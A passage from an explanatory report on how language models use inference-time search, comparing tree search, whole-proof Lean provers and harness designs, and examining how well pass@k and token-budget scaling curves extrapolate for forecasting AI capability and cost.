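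The shorter time doesn't show that the 2025 systems used less compute either, because neither company has said how much hardware it used. For example, 1,000 chips running for 4.5 hours provide more chip time than 60 chips running for three days.

Tree search also did well in 2025. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that proved five of that year's six contest problems in Lean. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the system combines a proof-search model with MCTS and a pipeline for informal reasoning. The pipeline suggests lemmas, intermediate results that make the main proof easier, and the search proves them step by step. Systems that wrote in ordinary language solved the same number of problems in that contest.

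By 2026, the IMO could no longer distinguish between the best systems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score that July. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched it. An investor reported that four other models had scored 42 out of 42, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Claude, not the contest's organisers, graded that test. Neither article explains how any of these systems search.

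### Do formal provers still use trees?

Formal provers make a better comparison, because Lean checks all their proofs the same way. Some write a whole proof and check it afterwards, while others search through proof steps. The table uses scores that Kripner and Straka collected for MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate mathematics problems.

| Prover | How it finds proofs | Problems solved |
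|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover | Writes whole proofs and uses Lean's feedback heavily | 99.6% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 with a Gemini planner | Best-first search | 95.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Writes whole proofs, up to 32 attempts | 88.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | Best-first search | 86.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | Best-first search | 82.4% |
| NanoProof | Search in the style of AlphaProof, up to 16 attempts | 50.8% |

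A prover that writes whole proofs has the best score, but the ranking reflects differences between the models at least as much as differences in search. NanoProof is last partly because Kripner and Straka trained a small model from scratch, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. The BFS-Prover models started from a large pretrained language model, and their reported compute excludes what was used to train that model. Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether tree search with small models can compete with large general models at equal compute.

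They also give a practical reason for the popularity of whole proofs. Any large language model can write one without adaptation, whereas a tree search needs specially prepared training data and a close connection to Lean. Developers may therefore prefer whole proofs because they are easier to build on rather than because they use compute better. DeepSeek itself switched from MCTS to whole proofs with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

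A prover that gets no feedback until the end, though, has the harder task of working out for itself which goals remain after each step, much as the single-stream model had to work out each new Sokoban position. This may be why the strongest recent provers no longer fit neatly into either group. Seed-Prover 1.5, for example, learns during training to call tools while it works. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. Two other Lean agents, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

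### Who makes the decisions in a mixed design?

Many current systems split the search between a program and a model. How a system splits the work matters more than whether it is classed as in-context search or structured tree search.

Deep Think runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. Ordinary parallel sampling only chooses among finished answers, but Deep Think can also combine ideas from different lines. Luong and Lockhart don't explain whether a program or the model decides how many lines to run and when they exchange results.

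**Summaries that replace old context.** When a conversation grows too long for the context window, software can replace the older part with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls this compaction and says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both use it. The software controls when to replace text, but the model still selects what to try next. This lets a search continue beyond one context window, though the summary may lose useful details.

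A model can break a problem into parts and hand each to a **sub-agent**, which is another model or a copy of itself with a fresh context. The lead model chooses how to divide the problem, and a program runs the sub-agents and returns their reports. The lead model's context then contains only the results, not every dead end. Wei and colleagues describe such collaborative searches as a response to the limits of a single agent on complex tasks. The Gemini planner in BFS-Prover-V2 has a similar role. It is a general model that plans the proof, while a specialised prover searches for the steps.

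**Evolutionary loops** store complete solutions instead of partial ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies this approach to computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. The system shows some of the best versions so far to a language model, runs the changes the model proposes, and keeps the good ones for later rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49.

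An evolutionary loop resembles some forms of tree search. Wei and colleagues point out that some versions of MCTS also treat every state as a complete solution and every step as a revision of it. A test or proof checker can then score each state, which removes the need for a value function for unfinished work, one of the two obstacles DeepSeek couldn't overcome. The drawback is that the task must give partial credit, because if every wrong program scores zero, the loop has no basis for choosing which versions to keep.

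| Design | What the program decides | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search over proof steps | Which state to extend, and which steps are valid | Which steps to propose, and how promising a state is |
| Whole proofs, checked at the end | How many attempts to make, and which proofs are valid | Every step, and when to turn back |
| Deep Think's parallel streams | Not public | The reasoning within each stream |
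| Summaries of old context | When to replace old text | What to try next, and when to turn back |
| Sub-agents | How to run the copies and pass on their reports | How to divide the problem |
| Evolutionary loop | Which solutions to keep and which to show the model | How to change them |

The designs that search formal proofs or programs rely on an automatic check. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a system can verify final answers reliably, as in mathematics and programming. They report that MCTS typically improves results there by 10–40% over a single attempt in which the model always takes the most likely token. A single attempt uses far less compute, so these gains don't show that tree search would beat a long chain of thought given the same compute.

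### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of memory

An experiment from September 2026 shows how much the structure around a model can matter, even when no program chooses the branches. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

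The foundation ran the same model in two harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's context, tools and repeated calls. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations.

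ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

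TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $18,800, than the run that scored 62.7%, which cost about $26,100. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

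OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it studied the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. If that takes 5,000 tokens and a game lasts 100 actions, the model uses 500,000 tokens on work it could have done once. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

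These results are good evidence that a model's memory of its earlier work can matter more than how long it thinks at each turn. They don't show how much each setting contributed, because both experiments changed the two settings together. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so part of the gap may come from putting a model in conditions it wasn't trained for. A model from another company might lose less in the Standard harness.

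In both harnesses, the model decides what to try and when to change its plan, and the harness only affects how much of its past the model can use. Neither is a tree search, because neither program chooses which branch to extend. The experiment therefore compares two versions of in-context search, one of which has lost much of its record. Testing tree search would require another harness in which a program chose among stored branches, using the same model and the same number of tokens.

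Such a test would be awkward on this benchmark. Every action in a game counts towards the score, so a program that explored branches by playing them would do badly. It would first need a copy of the game's rules so that it could search without making real moves.

Astra built something like this for itself in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. According to ARC Prize, it wrote models of the games, search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The model chose what to search for and how, and ordinary code did the searching, so dead ends didn't have to pass through the model's context.

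## How well do results at one inference budget predict results at a larger one?

Testing a strong model at a large inference budget is expensive, so researchers often test it at small budgets and extrapolate. Short extrapolations can be accurate if the model, the search method and the problems stay the same. Over a longer range, the same measurements can fit both a curve that levels off below 100% and one that eventually reaches it.

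### Curves on a logarithmic axis

Hariri and colleagues define scaling curves that show a method's score at each budget, averaged over the problems and the method's randomness. Researchers usually plot the budget on a logarithmic axis, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000.

When accuracy rises in a straight line on a logarithmic token axis, each equal gain takes a constant multiple of the tokens needed for the previous one. Suppose accuracy is 30% at 1,000 tokens and rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase. The first 10 points take 9,000 extra tokens, the next 10 take 90,000, and the next 10 take 900,000. The line would reach 100% at 10 billion tokens, so it must flatten by then and may flatten much earlier.

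### Why a curve can flatten and then rise again

The easiest curve to work out is the one for parallel sampling with a perfect verifier. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails *k* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

For a single hard problem, this curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. It rises from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold, whatever the value of *p*. With *p* = 0.01, the rise occurs between about 10 and 230 attempts.

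A benchmark's curve is the average of its problems' curves, so its shape depends on the mix of problems. The table shows the share of problems solved for three invented benchmarks. In the first, half the problems have *p* = 0.1 and half have *p* = 0.0001. The second is the same, except that the harder half is impossible. The third has equal numbers of problems at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

| Attempts per problem | Half at 0.1, half at 0.0001 | Half at 0.1, half impossible | Four equal groups |
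|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 33% | 33% | 19% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 50% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 50% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The four equal groups produce an almost straight line between 10 and 10,000 attempts, because each tenfold increase brings another group within reach. With only two widely separated groups, the curve nearly flattens at 50% before later rising to 100%.

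The first two benchmarks would be hard to tell apart after only 100 attempts. If the first had 100 problems, there would be a 61% chance that the model had solved none of the 50 hard ones by then, in which case the results would look the same as if those problems were impossible.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured such curves with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It tested open models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and programming. Its measure, coverage, is pass@k averaged over the problems.

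The share of problems solved at least once rose steadily with more attempts in nearly every test. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. No one could have predicted the 57% from the one-attempt score, because if every problem had a 0.27% chance of being solved per attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved practically all of them. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

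Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of the curves:

coverage ≈ exp(*a* × *kᵇ*)

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data, and both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. For example, if *a* = −3 and *b* = −0.3, coverage is 5% with one attempt, 22% with 10, 47% with 100, 69% with 1,000 and 83% with 10,000. The fit was noticeably worse for some combinations of model and task, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

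The failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*, but the average over all problems falls much more slowly, as a power of *k*. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the number of very hard problems. After *k* attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/*k* per attempt, so the average failure rate depends on how many such problems there are.

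If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many failures. The failure rate falls more slowly if very hard problems are more common. For example, if the share of problems with a success rate below *x* is proportional to *x*^0.3 when *x* is small, the failure rate falls in proportion to *k*^(−0.3), and a tenfold increase in attempts only about halves it.

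Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a distribution of this kind produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, a power law requires such a distribution. They also checked individual problems in Brown and colleagues' data and found that the failure rates did fall exponentially.

This suggests that researchers can forecast better by estimating how success rates vary between problems and calculating the average curve from that, rather than extending the curve itself. On artificial data where the exponent was known, this method estimated it with roughly a tenth of the error of an ordinary line fit. However, 100 attempts per problem are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million, so a researcher with that much data has to assume the shape of the distribution at such low rates.

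### How much can a small test settle?

Suppose half the problems on a benchmark are still unsolved after 100 attempts each. If all the problems were equally hard, 1,000 attempts would leave only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, unsolved. If the unsolved problems were impossible, 1,000 attempts would still leave 50%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that the true figure lies between these two limits, and the failure rate at 100 attempts alone can't narrow the range.

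The number of successes on each problem gives more information. Using Brown and colleagues' data, Singh and Singh calculated how well 16 attempts per problem could predict the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. They assumed an unlimited supply of similar problems, which removed the effect of chance variation between problems. The highest failure rate consistent with the results was still between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the benchmark.

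Adding problems doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the same pattern. More attempts per problem can reduce it a great deal. With 64 attempts, the range for the two MATH tests shrank to about 3% of the failure rate. Estimates from a real test with about 100 problems would be less certain, since they would also have ordinary sampling error.

Curve fits avoid the ambiguity by assuming a shape, which can be wrong. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared forecasts from small samples with the results of 10,000 attempts. Straight-line fits on logarithmic axes sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems. Fitting a distribution of success rates, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, worked better but consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts.

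### When no verifier can pick out the right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. That is reasonable for Lean proofs, where a program checks every attempt, but ordinary mathematics problems also require a way to choose a single answer.

Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When they used a majority vote or a reward model (a trained model that scores answers) to choose one answer per problem, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

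Voting stops improving with more attempts because it favours common answers, and the correct answers that the extra attempts find are rare. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer at least once 97% of the time, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of attempts grows.

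Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's successful solutions to grade-school problems and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. A better verifier might therefore have recognised these solutions.

Imperfect tests also distort the curves for programming. Of the 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, 35 had at least one solution listed as correct that failed the benchmark's own tests, which makes coverage look too low. Tests that accept wrong programs make coverage look too high, and this error grows with the budget. If each wrong program has a one in 1,000 chance of passing, a model that makes 1,000 attempts will appear to solve about 63% of the problems it can't solve.

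### Predictable tree search on Hex boards

The clearest example of predictable tree search comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training.

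Jones rated every version by playing it against the others. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far each network fell short.

Between random and perfect play, the best networks gained about 500 Elo from each tenfold increase in training compute. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed to reach perfect play by about seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank as Jones added board sizes to the fit.

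Jones then varied the size of the search tree while leaving the networks unchanged. Every network had been trained with a tree of 64 nodes, which are the positions the search examines. He tested them on the 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. As the tree grew, each network's strength rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off when plotted on a logarithmic axis.

Training and search could also substitute for each other at a steady rate. With ten times as much training compute, a network played equally well using about one-fifteenth as much search. For example, if one network needed 450 nodes to reach a certain strength, another with ten times as much training would need about 30. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single node.

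*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a flexible curve to part of Jones's search data for one network and accurately predicted the rest. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers have found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

Searches with language models may not be as predictable. DeepSeek found that a language model's possible next steps are harder to list than legal moves, and that its partial solutions are harder to judge than board positions. On GSM8K, standard MCTS became less accurate with a larger budget. Jones also trained his networks on the same kind of search he used to test them, which is unusual for a general language model. He warned that the smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

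### Strong models at several budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested up to 12 recent models on seven benchmarks over a wide range of inference budgets (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The token limits were between 5 million and 100 million per run. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they were 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits.

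Each model worked in one long stream, with old text compacted. On the five main benchmarks, it could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the test, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other they told it only that the answer was saved.

Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath, TerminalBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a comparison at a small budget could understate the difference between them. On HealthBench (medical advice), every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

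Models that were told whether each answer was right had, in effect, a perfect verifier, so their curves are closer to pass@k than to the results a user without an answer key would get. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a low token limit can hide some abilities entirely. Models solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. With budgets below 30 million tokens, none of the models tested completed a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

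AISI also estimated how long a task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a person would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. Measured progress across models released over the past year was also about 60% faster at the larger limit. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because an earlier AISI report said the longest task in this set was 12 hours. AISI describes estimating high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets as an open question.

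A steep early gain doesn't necessarily last either. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) on four benchmarks, with budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used Elo ratings to compare each agent's solutions across budgets, then compared the gains with those from independent sampling.

Independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo from each tenfold increase in budget, because a player who draws ten times as many random numbers as an opponent is ten times as likely as the opponent to draw the highest one. Jones had noticed that his Hex results looked much like this game of chance. The agents kept improving throughout the range, but their gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then fell below independent sampling's 400 Elo. Extending the steep part of an agent's curve would therefore have overestimated its results at larger budgets.

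### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

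Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, so if the researchers had stopped every attempt at $200, it would have scored zero like the others. But it might have worked differently if it had been told about a lower limit, and it later solved one of the two problems for only $47.

Some attempts in the same run accidentally went over the limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the researchers' software assumed prices about half the real ones, so the attempts that ran out of money had actually used $545–572. With the extra money, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405. Almost doubling the budget thus raised the total from two to three, although the researchers left the third out of Astra's score.

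The researchers also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. The table includes the successes from the main run.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The main run solved two of them for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each, while the other three cost an average of at least $67,000. These numbers don't form a scaling curve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the extra attempts used different budgets and settings, and that some problems had more attempts than others.

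The results resemble a mixture of problems with very different success rates. Astra solved two problems every time and three some of the time, but failed all 172 attempts at another 56. If those attempts all had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1.7%. Some of the 56 problems could still be much easier than this suggests, because a model with a one in three chance of solving a problem fails three times in a row about 30% of the time.

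By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Several of the problems that Astra had failed to solve were therefore solvable, but this doesn't show that Astra would have solved them with a larger budget.

### What has to stay the same

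A scaling curve is specific to a model, a search method and a range of budgets. Applying it to a different model, method or range requires separate evidence.

The ranking of two search methods can reverse with only a fivefold increase in budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, choosing the best of several independent attempts solved 80.0% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its program after feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the independent attempts solved 77.8% and the loop solved 93.3%. The test is small, but the reversal is far larger than the variation between repeated runs. The Stanford comparison of in-context search with MCTS also found that the ranking reversed as the budget changed. On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness shifted Astra's score by tens of points.

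Even a plateau may be specific to the method used. In *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026), a standard method of sampling and choosing answers improved very little on average across four mathematics datasets when the budget rose from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. Spending more of the budget on trying different openings removed most of the plateau.

Results sometimes carry over from one model to another. Brown and colleagues found that the curves of models from the same family had nearly the same shape on a given task and differed mainly in where they started to rise. If a small model needs ten times as many attempts to go from 20% to 40%, a larger one from the same family probably needs about the same increase. But AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens, so this rule may not hold across generations.

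Researchers can test an extrapolation before relying on it by fitting the curve to results from the smaller budgets and checking how well it predicts the measured results at the largest ones. They can also record why each run stopped, as *Beyond Fixed Budgets* did, because a larger budget won't help a search that has nothing left to explore.

Results for individual problems are also more informative than the average. In the invented benchmark with two groups of problems, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts raises the average by only about five points, so performance seems to be leveling off. But with 50 hard problems, there is a 99% chance that the model solves at least one of them within 1,000 attempts per problem, which would show that they aren't all impossible.

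## What do the differences imply for forecasts of AI capability?

Most people use very little compute on each question they ask a language model. If results keep improving with larger compute budgets, existing models can already do things that nobody has yet used enough compute to observe. Forecasters have to estimate how far the improvement continues, which depends partly on which kind of search uses the extra compute.

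### Eight orders of magnitude

In 2024, Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, gave a rough argument that this unused capability is very large. A typical query costs about a cent, while people would pay millions of dollars to solve some problems. A million dollars is 100 million times as much as a cent. OpenAI's graph for o1 showed accuracy rising steadily with inference compute, so there seemed to be a lot of room for further gains.

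Critics replied that a trend over a narrow range isn't a scaling law. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), calculates that the graph covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase, so it can't show what happens over the other six orders of magnitude. Developers can spend a hundred million dollars on training a model once, but not on every answer, so they have tested this trend much less than the scaling laws for training. One critic was sure that o1 couldn't beat the final boss in Minecraft even with a quadrillion times as much thinking time.

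The tested range has grown since then. Astra's attempts at the Erdős conjectures had a limit of $300 each, which is 30,000 times a cent. They produced two solutions, so part of the unused capability is real, but attempts with the same limit produced nothing on most of the other problems.

A single stream also can't use all eight orders of magnitude of spending. At $10 per million tokens, a cent buys 1,000 tokens and $10 fills a million-token context window, the size Ord gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That range covers only three of the eight orders of magnitude. To spend more, the system has to compact old text, run many streams or keep a tree outside the model, so forecasts for very large budgets depend mostly on the structure around the model.

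A model can use any amount of compute by making more independent attempts, but something has to pick out the right answer. If one attempt in 100 million is correct and a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a million, the checker will pass about 100 bad answers for each good one. A formal proof checker such as Lean could find the good one, but a model trained to judge answers probably couldn't.

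### What each answer about search would mean

If in-context search improves at the same rate as tree search, a forecaster can ignore the search method and track token budgets and prices. Suppose accuracy on a benchmark rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens. If each year users double their spending per problem and the price of a token falls to a fifth of what it was, they buy ten times as many tokens, and accuracy rises 10 points a year until this trend flattens.

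If in-context search stops improving early, results from single streams understate what the same model could do. A better harness could then cause a jump in capability without a new training run. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large such a jump can be, but the harness there improved the model's memory and didn't add a tree. Standard MCTS can also get worse with a larger budget. Forecasters should therefore track results from the best known harness and allow for a better one, without assuming that tree search will provide it.

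If the gains are exponential only where a model can find its errors early, forecasts have to differ by field. In a field where each extra step multiplies the required compute by five, 100 million times as much compute would let a model solve problems only 11 steps longer. The same increase would be enough for problems 10,000 times as large if the required compute grew with the square of the problem's size.

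Formal proofs and programs with good tests are closest to the favourable case, because a checker rejects many wrong steps immediately. A business strategy or a long medical study may give no sign of a mistake until the end, so forecasts that extrapolate to such work from mathematics and programming will probably be too optimistic. Even in mathematics, a checker such as Lean can't detect that a valid step leads nowhere, so having one doesn't guarantee the favourable case.

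All three situations can exist at once on different tasks.

### Inference in place of training

Forecasters who rely on training compute need to know how much of it inference compute can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) made early estimates in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, based on five techniques, including MCTS, repeated sampling and chain of thought. The table shows what they expected for models such as GPT-4.

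| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About a factor of 10 |
| Sequential reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About a factor of 100 |
| Cheap checking, and many attempts at low cost | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 |

They had seen the last case only in programming and formal mathematics, and they excluded tasks that need specific factual knowledge. They also expected combined techniques to usually save less than the sum of their separate savings, because two techniques often work in the same way. In Hex, the tradeoff between training and MCTS disappeared as the system approached perfect play.

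Whether it is cheaper to spend more on training or on inference depends on how many answers people want. Suppose one model costs $100 million to train and $1 per answer, while another costs $10 million to train but needs $16 of inference per answer to do equally well. The second is cheaper in total for fewer than six million answers. A company serving the public would choose the first, but a government or laboratory with a few important problems would do better with the second.

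These estimates predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a similar rate using public results for newer models. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The paper gives this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The gap in inference operations would be smaller still, because a model with more training compute is usually larger and uses more operations per token.

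The same analysis found diminishing returns in every half-year of releases, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. But its curves connect the best results of different models, so a flat section may only mean that the models that generated the most tokens weren't the best ones. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, where Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings.

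The rate of exchange between training and inference compute also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra inference on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. If large models use extra tokens better on hard tasks, the benefits of training and inference compute partly depend on each other there, and a forecaster can't simply convert one into the other.

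### Making an expensive answer cheap

A developer can also train a model on the results of its own searches. The model then learns to produce directly, or with less search, what it previously needed a long search to find. The developer runs those searches once, and every later user benefits.

The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which Ord (2025) describes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. A network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and MCTS used it to play 25,000 games, choosing better moves than the network could alone. The developers then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the results of the games. The improved network guided a stronger search, which produced better training data, and the cycle repeated.

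After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of a professional player. AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739. So the network had learned much of the search's skill, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

If the same cycle works for language models, results at very high budgets are an early sign of what ordinary users will soon get. A forecaster who dismisses a $10,000 solution would then underestimate the next year's progress. The cycle would also add to the expected gap between fields, because search supplies good training data most easily in those where a program can check the answers.

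Ord thinks it's unclear whether the cycle will work. Progress might stop after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model. DeepSeek couldn't get its MCTS version to keep improving, although *DeepSearch* later had some success with a small model. Developers already commonly use a weaker form, training small models on the reasoning of large ones. This makes existing abilities cheaper to use but doesn't by itself improve the best model.

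### Do the gains stay expensive?

Ord expects inference to become the main way to improve results with more compute, and he argues that this has a lasting cost. On OpenAI's graph for o1, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised accuracy on an AIME test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

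Scaling up reinforcement learning was affordable while it was a tiny part of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises total training costs by only about 9%. But once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as the rest of training, as xAI reported for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Developers would then have to rely on longer chains of thought, which add to the cost of every use.

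The exchange rate can't hold for every model, because a model with no reinforcement learning could then match a reasoning model by writing 100 times as much. Ord himself argues that reinforcement learning's most important effect may be teaching models to use longer chains well.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees about longer chains but considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because OpenAI removed the numbers from its plot's compute axis, the plot has only a few data points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO per tenfold increase in compute, though the study used far less compute than o1 did.

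The larger disagreement is about how long high costs last. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord calculates an hourly cost for AI agents by dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. His data come from a chart by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

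Costs rise steeply near the limit of what an agent can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it succeeded at half the time. Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that the real costs might be several times lower.

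Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a higher total cost doesn't necessarily mean worse value. If a model moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and uses ten times as much compute, it still costs the same fraction of what a human would be paid for the same work. The model gets closer to being uneconomic only if that fraction rises.

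Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, but its graphs use invented data. It also suggests that in fields where answers are easy to check, eight times as much inference might let a model do tasks twice as long. If so, a model that starts out costing 1% as much as a person could handle tasks ten times as long before it cost as much as a person.

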